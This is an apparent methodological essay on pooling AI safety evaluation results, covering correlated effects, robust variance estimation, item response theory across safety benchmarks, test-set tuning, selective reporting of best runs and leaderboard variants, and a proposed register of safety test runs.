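Yᵢⱼ = μ + uⱼ + vᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here Yᵢⱼ is result i from group j (a lab, in the illustrative review), and μ is the overall average effect. The term uⱼ is how far the lab's true average lies from μ, vᵢⱼ is how far this result's true effect lies from the lab's average, and eᵢⱼ is the chance error. The model allows chance errors from the same lab to be correlated. Studies rarely report that correlation, so reviewers normally assume a value, such as 0.6, and check how much the answer changes with other values.

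Pustejovsky and Tipton illustrate the model with 1,198 results from 117 trials of brief alcohol interventions for young people. The median trial had six results, and one had 108. With so many trials, the data contain useful information about variation both between and within trials.

Four labs are too few to give a good estimate of how much results vary between labs. Even if reviewers knew each lab's true average exactly and effects were normally distributed, the 95% interval for the standard deviation across labs in general would run from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate. The model also assumes that errors in different groups are uncorrelated, so grouping by lab doesn't account for errors caused by a benchmark that all four labs use. Some models allow overlapping groups for labs, benchmarks and judges, but twelve reports are too few to estimate so many sources of variation.

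Knowing the results can also bias the choice among such models, so Pustejovsky and Tipton advise basing it on the structure of the data, ideally in a preregistered plan.

### Measuring the correlations from item-level data

If labs released their results for each prompt, reviewers could estimate the correlation from shared prompts instead of assuming it. They could draw 220 prompts at random from the shared set, allowing repeats, and recalculate every report's effect on the same draw. Repeating this thousands of times would give them an estimate of the covariance matrix, which lists the variance of each effect and the covariance of each pair. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, argue more generally that evaluators need such data to diagnose what is wrong with a test.

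The reviewers then choose the weights that make the average most precise. For two reports, the weight of the first is:

(s₂² − r × s₁ × s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r × s₁ × s₂)

Weighting two reports to minimize the standard error of their average can give odd results when r, the correlation between their errors, is high. Suppose a report with a standard error of 0.20 finds an effect of −0.30, and one with a standard error of 0.30 finds −0.10. At r = 0.5, the more precise report gets 86% of the weight and the average is −0.27. At r = 0.8, it gets 124%, the other gets −24%, and the average is −0.35, which is outside the range of the two results. The calculation is correct if r is 0.8, but a moderate mistake in r would change the answer considerably.

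Drawing different prompts also reveals only the errors that come from prompts. If all the labs used one base model, redrawing the prompts can't show how the results would differ on another model. A judge that misclassifies polite refusals will do so in every draw, so its bias will not appear in the matrix.

### Robust variance estimation

Hedges, Tipton and Johnson (2010), in *Robust variance estimation in metaregression with dependent effect size estimates*, introduced a method that doesn't require reviewers to know the correlations. Reviewers start with a rough guess about the dependence and use it to set the weights. They calculate the average and each result's distance from it. Within each lab they add up the weighted distances, then square the lab's total, and finally add the squares across labs:

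SE² = Σⱼ (Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ(Yᵢⱼ − M))² / (ΣW)²

When a lab's results tend to err in the same direction, their distances from the average add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. If there are enough labs, a wrong guess about the dependence between results makes the average less precise but leaves the standard error valid. One lab's squared total is a very crude measure of its uncertainty, so the method relies on averaging over many labs. Simulations by Hedges, Tipton and Johnson suggest that it may be accurate with as few as 20 to 40 studies.

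With fewer studies, the basic method tends to produce too many false positives. *Small sample adjustments for robust variance estimation with meta-regression* (Tipton, 2015) provides corrections. Suppose the four labs in the illustrative review have averages of −0.10, −0.20, −0.30 and −0.40. The uncorrected standard error is 0.056, which gives an interval from −0.36 to −0.14, the same interval reviewers would get by ignoring dependence. The correction raises the standard error to 0.065 and replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 3.18, because four labs provide only three independent comparisons. The corrected interval runs from −0.46 to −0.04.

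The corrected interval reflects the uncertainty better, but it still assumes that the labs are independent. The method measures distances from the pooled average, so neither it nor Q can detect an error common to all four labs. If reviewers treat all twelve reports as one group because they share a benchmark, they can't use the method, since the distances within that group add up to zero.

A review this small would do better to publish the average under several assumed correlations, as in the table above, than to rely on any one of these methods. The protocol should name the correlations in advance and require reviewers to record the prompts, base model, judge and baseline run behind each report. A reader could then see that the conclusion holds at r = 0.2 but not at r = 0.5, and decide which correlation is more plausible.

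### How much safety benchmarks overlap

Using different benchmarks would reduce the dependence between studies caused by shared prompts, but two benchmarks with different prompts may still measure the same behaviour. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates a test-taker's ability and each question's properties from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the test-takers were 192 language models, the questions were 5,255 prompts from eight safety benchmarks, and the "right" answer was the one the benchmark rewarded.

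Their main model gives the probability that a model passes an item:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, which is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. When θ equals b, the model has a 50% chance of passing. If b is 0 and a is 2, a model with an ability of 1 passes 88% of the time and one with an ability of −1 passes 12% of the time. If a is only 0.5, they pass 62% and 38% of the time, so the item is less useful for telling which model is better.

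The team collected one answer from each available model to each prompt and scored it with the benchmark's own judge. They removed items that did not distinguish between any of the models, which left 5,067. They then estimated each model's ability separately for each benchmark and ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying traits that could explain the correlations, positive or negative, between models' results on different benchmarks.

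One factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with abilities on OR-Bench-Hard, which gives models credit for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. A model can therefore do better on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, and worse on OR-Bench-Hard, just by refusing more often.

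HarmBench and SORRY-Bench probably measure the same behaviour, so a review that treated good results on them as evidence of two kinds of safety would count that behaviour twice. If it averaged them with OR-Bench-Hard results, a loss in usefulness could cancel out a gain in refusals of harmful requests. The example protocol avoids the second mistake by keeping harmful compliance and refusals of harmless requests separate.

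The correlation of 0.89 shows that the two benchmarks rank models similarly. It does not show that two labs' estimates of a technique's effect contain the same chance error, so it should not be used as r in the dependence formula. It also comes from comparing finished models, which differ in many ways, so a narrow technique could still improve a model's score on one benchmark without changing its score on the other.

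The third factor, which links AdvBench (a set of plain harmful requests) with Health-ORSC (a test about health), may partly reflect how the two were scored. The study scored only these two of the eight benchmarks by string matching, which looks for fixed phrases in an answer. Models that phrase their refusals in the expected way could do well on both, regardless of what else the benchmarks have in common.

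### Doubts about item response theory for AI

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they cannot cleanly decide between two factors and three, because one version of a standard test supported two and another supported three. The number also depends on which benchmarks researchers include. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, analysed 100 models on 16 benchmarks and found two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning. Six of those benchmarks were reasoning tests, so a reasoning dimension is unsurprising. But scores on BBQ, a test of social bias that developers usually class as a safety benchmark, correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and hardly at all with safety.

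A single benchmark may also measure more than one trait. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed the answers of 81 models to 398 HarmBench items. They hid a fifth of the answers and compared ways of predicting them. Giving each model separate abilities for direct requests, requests with a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text predicted the hidden answers better than giving it a single ability. Separating direct from contextual requests still improved the predictions after the researchers removed the copyright items, but by much less. This is a problem for the main analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, which gives each model one HarmBench ability before comparing benchmarks.

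Stewart and colleagues also found 13 questions on which the performance of OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated overall ability differed more than chance would explain. When they matched models separately on each of the three abilities, only one such question remained. The single score had made differences in the models' mix of abilities look like differences between developers. The researchers caution that the finer matching could also have hidden real differences between the companies.

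A more basic difficulty is that AI benchmarks have thousands of questions and perhaps a hundred models, whereas human exams may have thousands of candidates and a few dozen questions. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 combinations of data and methods based on six benchmarks. Traditional methods could become too slow to use on large benchmarks. Faster ones could give unreliable rankings and unreliable estimates of question properties when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a normal curve.

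Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had the problem of small samples themselves. They split their models into two halves, estimated the items' discrimination separately in each, and checked whether the 25 most discriminating items in one half also discriminated well in the other. On HarmBench, those items kept only 38% of their estimated discrimination. This rose to 76% after they added assumptions that discouraged extreme values.

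The models are not independent of one another either. Of the 192, 36 came from Alibaba's Qwen family, so the effective sample size was smaller than 192. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reduced this problem by choosing 114 models whose patterns of right and wrong answers all had pairwise correlations below 0.8. The overlap between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench is large enough that it probably doesn't depend on these details. The exact number of factors, and the names researchers give them, deserve less confidence.

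### Tuning to a public test set

Labs can also adapt their techniques to a shared public benchmark. When a developer repeatedly adjusts a technique and checks its score, some of the improvement comes from fitting the quirks of those prompts. If several labs do this on the same benchmark, their results will share a bias in the technique's favour.

*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) explains that, in theory, an analyst who adapts to earlier scores can overfit substantially in relatively few tries, although having more possible answers offers some protection. Safety tests often have only two outcomes, harmful or not, so they get less of this protection. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork and colleagues, 2014) pointed to Kaggle competitions, where scores on a reused test set were often clearly better than scores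 on data that competitors had never been able to query.

Later evidence was more reassuring. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes how Recht and colleagues tested image-recognition models on new pictures in 2019, after years of heavy reuse of the ImageNet benchmark. The models stayed in nearly the same order. Roelofs and colleagues likewise found that public Kaggle rankings predicted the rankings on private data well. This fits the earlier observation, because every score can be inflated without changing which model is best. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania and colleagues (2019) suggest that the damage is limited because many models make similar predictions, so trying another one gives fewer new chances to fit the test set's peculiarities.

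Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much tuning on the test set inflates reported accuracy. They trained 36,000 models on two image or signal tasks and three language tasks. In each run they tried 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and compared choosing the best on a separate validation set with choosing it on the test set itself. Choosing on the test set raised reported accuracy by an average of about 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a standard image benchmark, and about 1.3 points on MRPC, a small test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. On CIFAR-10, both methods picked the same settings in nearly half the runs. On every benchmark, both methods ranked the same model first, and the only changes in rank were between models too close to tell apart.

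A meta-analysis, however, needs the size of an effect, not just a ranking. Much of the inflation will cancel if a lab tunes the technique and the baseline equally hard on the test set, but all of it will be added to the estimated effect if the lab tunes only the technique. In the 220-prompt test, lowering the rate of harmful answers with the technique by a further 1.3 points would change the log odds ratio from −0.25 to −0.31. An error of that size seems trivial on a leaderboard, but it would make the effect look almost a quarter larger.

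Safety benchmarks are also smaller than the image benchmarks behind the reassuring results. The ImageNet test set has 50,000 pictures, enough to give a rate of 34% a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. With 220 items, the standard error is 3.2 points, so a developer has much more noise to exploit. Fregonara and colleagues caution that they studied random searches, one at a time. A person or an AI agent that learns from each score could overfit more, and their experiment does not measure what happens when many groups reuse a benchmark for years.

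They want researchers to disclose any tuning on the test set. Reviewers could record this for each report, along with whether the baseline was tuned the same way. Reviewers could also ask labs to rerun the finished technique on new prompts written in the same way as the old ones. When Fregonara and colleagues did something similar with a replacement set of 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10, the settings chosen on the original test set no longer had a clear advantage.

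## How far can undisclosed runs distort a pooled result?

If each lab reports only its best attempt at a technique, pooling the reports can make a useless technique look reliably effective. Reviewers can allow for a lab tuning a technique on its test set if the lab discloses it, but they can't allow for attempts they never hear about.

### What can be missing

*Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses* (Sterne, Sutton and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three ways missing results can bias a review. The examples from AI safety are invented.

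| Problem | What happens | Example for a safety technique |
|---|---|---|
| Publication bias | Reviewers never find a study, because its results are hidden or hard to find | A lab drops a technique that failed and publishes nothing |
| Selective outcome reporting | A study leaves out something the researchers measured | A report gives harmful compliance but omits refusals of harmless requests |
| Selective analysis reporting | Researchers publish the most favourable of several analyses | A lab repeats the whole experiment ten times and reports the best run |

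Missing outcomes are the easiest of these to detect, because reviewers can compare a report with its protocol. *Investigating and dealing with publication bias and other reporting biases in meta-analyses* (Page, Sterne and colleagues, 2020) cites a comparison of 227 medical protocols with the resulting articles, which omitted 7% of the planned primary outcomes and 19% of the secondary ones. Another study, of 67 trials in five leading medical journals, found no results for 42% of the planned outcomes. Without a protocol, reviewers can still ask what the researchers must have measured. Page and colleagues say that a trial for shoulder disorders that doesn't mention pain should raise suspicion, and the same is true of a report on refusal training that doesn't mention harmless requests.

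Unpublished studies can distort a pooled result considerably. Suppose 24 labs each run one test of a technique that has no effect, with a standard error of 0.20, and only the 12 with the more favourable results publish. The published log odds ratios will average about −0.15 instead of zero. Labs can distort the result even more by reporting only the best of many runs, even if every lab publishes.

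### The best of ten useless runs

If a lab tests a useless technique ten times, its results will scatter around zero. On average, the most favourable of ten independent results lies 1.54 standard errors from the true value. With a standard error of 0.20, the lab's best result will therefore average a log odds ratio of −0.31, and the technique will appear to cut the odds of harmful compliance by about a quarter.

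Runs from one lab are seldom independent, because they often share a baseline run. The lab gains nothing by choosing among errors that all its runs share, so only the remaining variation matters:

expected best result = −m × SE × √(1 − r)

Here r is the correlation between the errors of any two runs, and m is the average maximum of as many independent standard normal draws as there are runs. A shared baseline alone makes r about 0.5, as in the earlier 220-prompt example.

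| Runs per report | Expected best result, r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.11 | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| 5 | −0.23 | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| 10 | −0.31 | −0.22 | −0.14 |
| 50 | −0.45 | −0.32 | −0.20 |

The technique in the illustrative review has no effect. But if each of the twelve reports gave the best of ten independent runs, the pooled estimate would be about −0.31, with a 95% interval from −0.42 to −0.19. If the runs within each lab had a correlation of 0.5, the estimate would be about −0.22, with an interval from −0.33 to −0.10. Both intervals exclude zero.

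The individual reports would not look suspicious. If the ten runs were independent, only about 22% of reports would be statistically significant in the technique's favour, so reviewers would see two or three clear successes among twelve, along with modest improvements. The results would also agree unusually well, because the best of ten runs varies less than a single run. The heterogeneity statistic Q would average about 3.8 instead of 11, or 7.4 if the correlation between runs were 0.5. Reviewers would typically estimate no heterogeneity and might take the agreement as a good sign.

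### Why the usual tests miss it

Reviewers commonly look for missing studies with a funnel plot, which shows each study as a dot. The horizontal axis is the study's effect and the vertical axis is its standard error, with the most precise studies at the top. Small studies scatter more widely, so without bias or real differences between studies, the dots should form a symmetrical upside-down funnel. If small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished, one bottom corner will be emptier than the other.

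In the illustrative review, every standard error is 0.20, so the dots on a funnel plot would lie on a horizontal line. Sterne and colleagues advise against testing for asymmetry when the standard errors are all similar or when there are fewer than ten studies. Standard errors could often be similar in safety reviews, since labs that use the same benchmark usually run the same number of prompts.

Egger's test fits a line through the reported effects, giving precise studies more weight, and checks whether the effect changes with the standard error. It could detect undisclosed runs if test sizes varied widely. If labs reported only the best of ten independent runs of a useless technique, the reported effect would average −0.15 at a standard error of 0.10 and −0.62 at 0.40. A line through these points reaches zero, the technique's true effect, where the standard error is zero. But this works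 only if labs with large and small tests make similar numbers of runs. A technique that really works better in the smaller studies would produce the same pattern.

Egger's test is also less reliable for log odds ratios, because their standard errors depend partly on the size of the effect. In the 220-prompt test, the standard error is 0.20 when the technique cuts harmful answers from 88 to 75. If the technique cut them to 5, the standard error would be 0.47 with the same number of prompts. A review of techniques with very different effects could therefore have a lopsided funnel plot even if every lab reported all its results. Sterne and colleagues recommend modified tests that reduce this problem, but those also need a range of study sizes.

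Trim-and-fill is meant to correct the average. It removes the most extreme dots from the fuller side of the funnel until the rest look symmetrical, and estimates the centre from those that remain. It then restores the removed dots and adds a mirror image of each on the other side. If all the results have shifted by about the same amount, there is little asymmetry to correct, so the average will stay close to the wrong value.

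Selection models instead assume that a result's chance of publication depends on its p-value. If a model estimates that non-significant results are half as likely to be published as significant ones, it in effect counts each published non-significant result twice. This suits a field in which journals reject null results, but not one in which labs publish their best run whether or not it is significant. About nine of the twelve reports would be non-significant, which would give the model little evidence of selection. Twelve reports are also too few to estimate selection well.

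When larger and smaller studies disagree, a random-effects model can increase the distortion by giving the small ones more weight. Sterne and colleagues describe trials of magnesium after heart attacks. A meta-analysis of small trials had found fewer deaths with magnesium, but a very large trial, ISIS-4, found no benefit. A fixed-effect average that included ISIS-4 gave it 90% of the weight and showed no benefit, while a random-effects average still favoured magnesium. Sterne and colleagues advise comparing the two averages when a funnel plot is lopsided and the results vary. The example protocol specifies only a random-effects average and should add that comparison.

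*ROB-ME* (Page, Sterne and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for judging how missing evidence could affect a particular meta-analysis, which earlier methods did not do. Reviewers can also look for warning signs that don't depend on the shape of a plot. Page and colleagues' earlier paper lists several, including a fast-moving field, where favourable results may appear first, and a review that did not search for unpublished studies.

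### Averaging a lab's own selected studies

Psychologists often combine several experiments from one paper into an "internal meta-analysis". Vosgerau, Simonsohn and colleagues (2018), in *Don't Trust Internal Meta-Analysis*, show how a slight bias in each experiment can dominate the average. They simulated 20 studies of an effect that did not exist. For each study, they ran two analyses and reported the one with the more positive result. None of the 20 studies was significant on its own, but their average was, with p = 0.0049.

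In another simulation, selective analysis raised each study's false-positive rate from 2.5% to 8%. Averaging ten such studies produced a false positive 83% of the time, because the studies were all biased in the same direction.

The illustrative review is just as easily distorted. If every report gave the better of only two independent runs of a technique that had no effect, the twelve results would average −0.11, and the pooled 95% interval would exclude zero in the technique's favour about half the time. Without this selection, that error would occur 2.5% of the time.

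Disclosing more runs may not reduce the distortion if the lab chooses which ones to add. Vosgerau and colleagues imagine a study with p = 0.049 and two unpublished studies of the same size, both with p = 0.20, one pointing in the expected direction and the other in the opposite direction. The average of all three is not significant. If the researchers find a reason to exclude the unfavourable study, the average of the other two has p = 0.021, which looks stronger than the original result. An AI lab could do this without intending to deceive, because someone will usually look for a bug when a training run gives a poor result but may not check a successful run as closely.

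Later evidence corrects such an average slowly, which matters for a living review. Vosgerau and colleagues found that adding one honest replication to a falsely significant ten-study average left it significant 89% of the time. Repeating all ten studies and adding the results still left 47% of the false positives significant. In the illustrative review, suppose the first twelve reports were each the best of ten independent runs and averaged −0.31. Under the fixed-effect model, the interval would not include zero until 77 more reports of the same size, averaging exactly zero, had been added, so the reviewers would do better to find out how the first twelve labs chose their results.

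### What happened on a public leaderboard

The clearest evidence that AI companies test many private variants comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a leaderboard of general ability. Its users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. These votes determine each model's rating. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected a sample of these contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the period before it released Llama 4, or 43 including a separate leaderboard for tasks with images. According to the paper's conference abstract, Meta then made one model public, which ranked second. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which also competes on the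 leaderboard, and they disclose this.

Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they could only use simulations to estimate how much Meta might have gained. One summary in the paper still gives about 100 points from ten variants, but the revised simulation gives about 50 points from 20. A 50-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of votes.

They also experimented on the real leaderboard. Two identical copies of one Cohere model received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In either case, a company allowed to withdraw the lower score could have climbed several places.

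Arena replied that the ratings of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap was ordinary noise. This is true but doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can choose the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. With margins of about 21 points on each rating, choosing the higher one would add about 6 points on average.

Arena's criticism of the 100-point figure is stronger. Arena argues that the original simulation's result was determined by an arbitrary spread of abilities among the variants. In Arena's own simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note, distinguishes choosing a model that is better, which a benchmark should help companies do, from choosing one that was lucky.

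The two sides give fairly close estimates of how much luck can raise the top score. According to Singh and colleagues, the standard error of a rating is about 6.3 points with 3,000 votes, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high on average. The two sides mainly disagree about variants with different abilities. Suppose the true ratings of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, an example value from Singh and colleagues. The top scorer would be about 47 points above the variants' average, but about 43 of those points would reflect real ability.

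Safety tests are often much smaller, so luck would account for more of the gain. Suppose a lab compares ten versions of refusal training with one baseline on 220 prompts. Each comparison has a standard error of 0.20, the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the versions' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.10. The best result would look about 0.27 better than the average version, and about 0.18 of that would be luck. The remaining 0.09 would be a real advantage, at least on tests of this kind. Reviewers should attribute that advantage to the specific version the lab selected, since other labs' versions of refusal training may not share it.

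Arena also has a remedy that most safety benchmarks lack. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still lets companies test several private variants and receive the results privately. But if a company releases a model that it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until users have cast enough new votes. Because these votes played no part in choosing the model, they gradually dilute the effect of the lucky votes that did. A fixed set of 220 prompts receives no new data, so the selected score stays in the literature.

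### How many hidden runs a result can survive

Reviewers rarely know how many runs a lab has hidden. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore turn the question round and calculate how many hidden variants a published lead could survive. They suppose that a company privately tests k variants of a model, submits the best and compares it with a fixed competitor. If none of the variants is truly better than the competitor, the chance of a lead at least as large as the published one is at most:

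p = 1 − E[Φ((z − √r × G) / √(1 − r))ᵏ]

Here z is the lead divided by its standard error, r is the correlation between the variants' leads, and G is a standard normal variable that represents the errors the variants share. Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value, and E is the average over G. The bracketed term is the probability that all k variants fall short of the published lead. Yang and Chen find the largest k for which p is at most 0.05 and plot it against r.

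The same formula applies to a safety report. Suppose a report finds a log odds ratio of −0.48 with a standard error of 0.20, giving a z of 2.4. The result survives up to six runs if their errors are independent and up to eight if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. If the runs are perfectly correlated, it survives any number, because a lab gains nothing by choosing among identical results. A report with the illustrative review's average of −0.25 and the same standard error has a z of 1.25 and would fail even if the lab had made a single run.

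Yang and Chen found the same weakness on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average score on six ability benchmarks. They examined 394 pairs of adjacently ranked models from different organisations. The higher-ranked model was significantly better in only three pairs, even under an ordinary test that ignored hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Most claims that the higher-ranked model was better therefore lacked statistical support even before accounting for hidden selection.

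The top-ranked model led by 2.61 standard errors. With 27 hidden variants, the number found at Meta, its claim to first place would hold only if every pair of variants had scores correlated at 0.69 or higher. Allowing for uncertainty in the other estimates raises that threshold to 0.85. One claim on a later version of the leaderboard, with a lead of 3.01 standard errors, held up under every correction that Yang and Chen applied at 27 variants with a minimum correlation of 0.56.

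To see what correlations are plausible, Yang and Chen trained six families of related models. In the five families that used ordinary fine-tuning, the median correlation between scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.58. In the sixth, which learned from pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation), it was 0.81. Labs also use this method in safety training, so their hidden runs might inflate the pooled result less.

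The correlation also depends on how researchers measure it. In one family, it was 0.90 across individual test questions but 0.46 for the average of two benchmark scores. One benchmark had 14,042 questions and the other had 1,319, but both counted equally in the average. The smaller one therefore supplied about 91% of the chance variation, and the models were much less alike on that benchmark. When Yang and Chen allowed whole subjects instead of single questions to vary in the larger benchmark, the correlation of the average rose to 0.92. A safety report that averages a small jailbreak test with a large refusal test would have the same problem.

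These correlations are between models' scores, while a safety review needs the correlation between effects. If ρ₁ is the correlation between two versions' scores and ρ₂ is each version's correlation with the baseline, the conversion is:

r = (1 + ρ₁ − 2ρ₂) / (2 − 2ρ₂)

This assumes that all the scores are equally precise. If two versions resemble each other as much as they resemble the baseline (ρ₁ = ρ₂), r is 0.5. If ρ₁ is 0.8 and ρ₂ is 0.5, r is 0.8.

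Reviewers can also ask how many runs each lab would need to have made for a useless technique to produce a given pooled result. The table shows this number for the twelve labs and their illustrative average of −0.25.

| Correlation between a lab's runs | Runs per report that would explain −0.25 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 0.8 | More than 200 |

A living review could publish such a table beside its average. Sixteen runs per report seems quite possible when a small fine-tuning run takes half an hour, as it did in the Anthropic study whose AI agents tried about 150 methods on each problem. That many runs seems much less likely when each one requires retraining a frontier model.

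Both leaderboard studies cover tests of ability, and neither shows how many safety runs labs hide. Picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the result on any test, but a lab may not choose its models by their safety scores. If it picks the version that writes the best code, and the errors in coding and safety scores are unrelated, the choice does not bias the safety result. If the score it uses has a correlation of 0.5 with the errors in the safety test, the best of ten independent runs would overstate the effect by about 0.15 instead of 0.31. Bias is more likely in papers that promote a new safety technique, because their authors have a strong incentive to choose the version with the best safety score.

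Yang and Chen's method also assumes that the lab fixed its set of variants before it saw any scores. The guarantee doesn't cover a lab that designs each new variant in response to the last score, even if it later discloses exactly how many variants it tried.

### What registration did for medicine

Medicine's main remedy is to register trials before their results exist. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) showed how much the published record can differ from a complete one. It compared the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about them. The FDA holds such files on the trials that companies run to get a drug approved, and they include the planned outcomes and the results.

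The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Journals never published 22 of these, published 11 in a form that Turner and colleagues thought conveyed a positive result, and reported only 3 as negative or questionable. A reader of the journals would have seen 48 apparent successes in 51 trials (94%), while the FDA counted 38 in 74 (51%). The average effect in the journals was 32% larger than in the FDA's files. The drugs still worked better than a placebo on average, so missing results had exaggerated a real effect.

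Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at 55 large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Among the trials published before 2000, when the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened, 17 of 30 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Among those published later, all of which were registered, 2 of 25 (8%) did.

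This difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but registration may not explain all of it. Ordinary care for heart disease improved over the same decades, which left new treatments less room to help. The FDA comparison is better evidence about selective reporting because it compares the same trials in the FDA's files and in journals.

Registration also lets reviewers count the missing results. If a register lists ten eligible trials and only six have results, four are outstanding. Page and colleagues suggest that reviewers can restrict a meta-analysis to studies registered in advance, though the average may then be imprecise. If only four of the twelve illustrative reports had been registered in advance, and their results averaged −0.10, the interval would run from −0.30 to 0.10. Reviewers could no longer conclude that the technique worked, but they would better understand what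 the evidence supported.

### A register of safety runs

For AI, a register would have to record every time someone scored a version of the model on the test used in the report. Registering studies alone would not solve the problem, because one registered study could contain a hundred unreported runs. Counting training runs would also work less well, since a lab can save many versions during a single run and pick the one with the best score.

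| When | What the register would record |
|---|---|
| Before the first scored test | The technique, baseline, prompts, judge and number of attempts, and the rule for choosing which result to report |
| At each test | The date, the exact model version, the settings and the full result, including tests that crashed or that the lab abandoned |
| At publication | Which entry the report uses, how many others exist, and why the lab left each of them out |

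The exact version matters because a lab may test one model and release another. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer.

If a lab disclosed every score, reviewers could avoid selection bias by averaging all ten runs or using one that the lab had named in advance. If it disclosed only the number of runs, reviewers could still estimate the likely bias under several assumed correlations. Yang and Chen caution, however, that a declared number does not prove that the lab chose its candidates before seeing any scores.

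A register would be most reliable if someone other than the labs kept it. Arena handles every vote, so it already knows how many variants each company has tested. Singh and colleagues want it to publish every variant's score, with no option to withdraw it, and to limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. The operator of a safety benchmark could keep a similar record if it held the prompts privately and ran all the tests. Nobody can keep such a record for a benchmark that anyone can download, because a lab can test versions of a model offline and register only those that did well.

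Labs would have understandable reasons to resist logging every test. The entries could reveal unreleased models, a company's research direction and how much computing it uses. Records of failed safety tests might embarrass a company or help someone suing it, and detailed results could show attackers which methods work. Logging would also take time, and a lab that joined alone would look worse than competitors that kept publishing only their best runs. If the rules were too demanding, some labs might run fewer safety tests.

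Delayed publication would answer some of these objections. A lab could deposit its entries with an independent body, which would immediately confirm the number of runs to reviewers and release the details after the model came out. The lab could permanently withhold dangerous prompts and answers and still disclose the scores.

Making labs register would be harder. Cochrane notes that many medical journals now require registration before publishing a trial, but an AI company can publish a safety result on its own website. Conferences, benchmark operators and regulators could each require registration for the results they handle. Reviewers could also pool registered and unregistered results separately, which would give labs with sound results a reason to register.

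## When should a review decline to average, and what should it report instead?

Even if every lab registered every run, reviewers would still have to decide which results belong in the same average. Twelve complete and honest reports might cover four models, three benchmarks and two limits on the number of attempts. Some reviewers see such differences as a reason not to pool, while others think pooling is meant to handle them.

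### The case for pooling different studies

*Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* (Brini and Leung, 2026), a tutorial in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, argues that reviewers give up on averaging too easily. Studies always differ in their participants, treatments and methods, so a reviewer who insisted on perfect similarity could never pool anything. The random-effects model treats the studies as a sample from a wider range of possible studies and estimates the average effect across that range. In the tutorial's example, a telehealth review combines studies of diabetes with studies of chronic lung disease. Averaging them is a sensible way to study telehealth for long-term illness, and the reviewers can still compare the two conditions as subgroups.

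Refusing to pool may also achieve less than reviewers hope. McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, warn that readers given only a list of results will probably draw their own conclusions across the studies, perhaps by a worse method. They add that if studies are too diverse for a meta-analysis, the same objection applies to other ways of combining them.

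### The case against

Deeks and colleagues accept part of this argument. Combining different studies, which critics often call mixing apples and oranges, is reasonable if the question is broad enough to cover them all. For example, reviewers can average trials of several drugs from one class to learn how well the class works. Cochrane requires that the studies be similar enough for the average to mean something to a clinician, and that reviewers be clear about the question all the studies address.

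If the true effects vary, a fixed-effect average may describe an effect that does not exist in any population. If results vary because the studies have different biases, a random-effects average is correct only if the overestimates and underestimates balance, which Deeks and colleagues consider unlikely.

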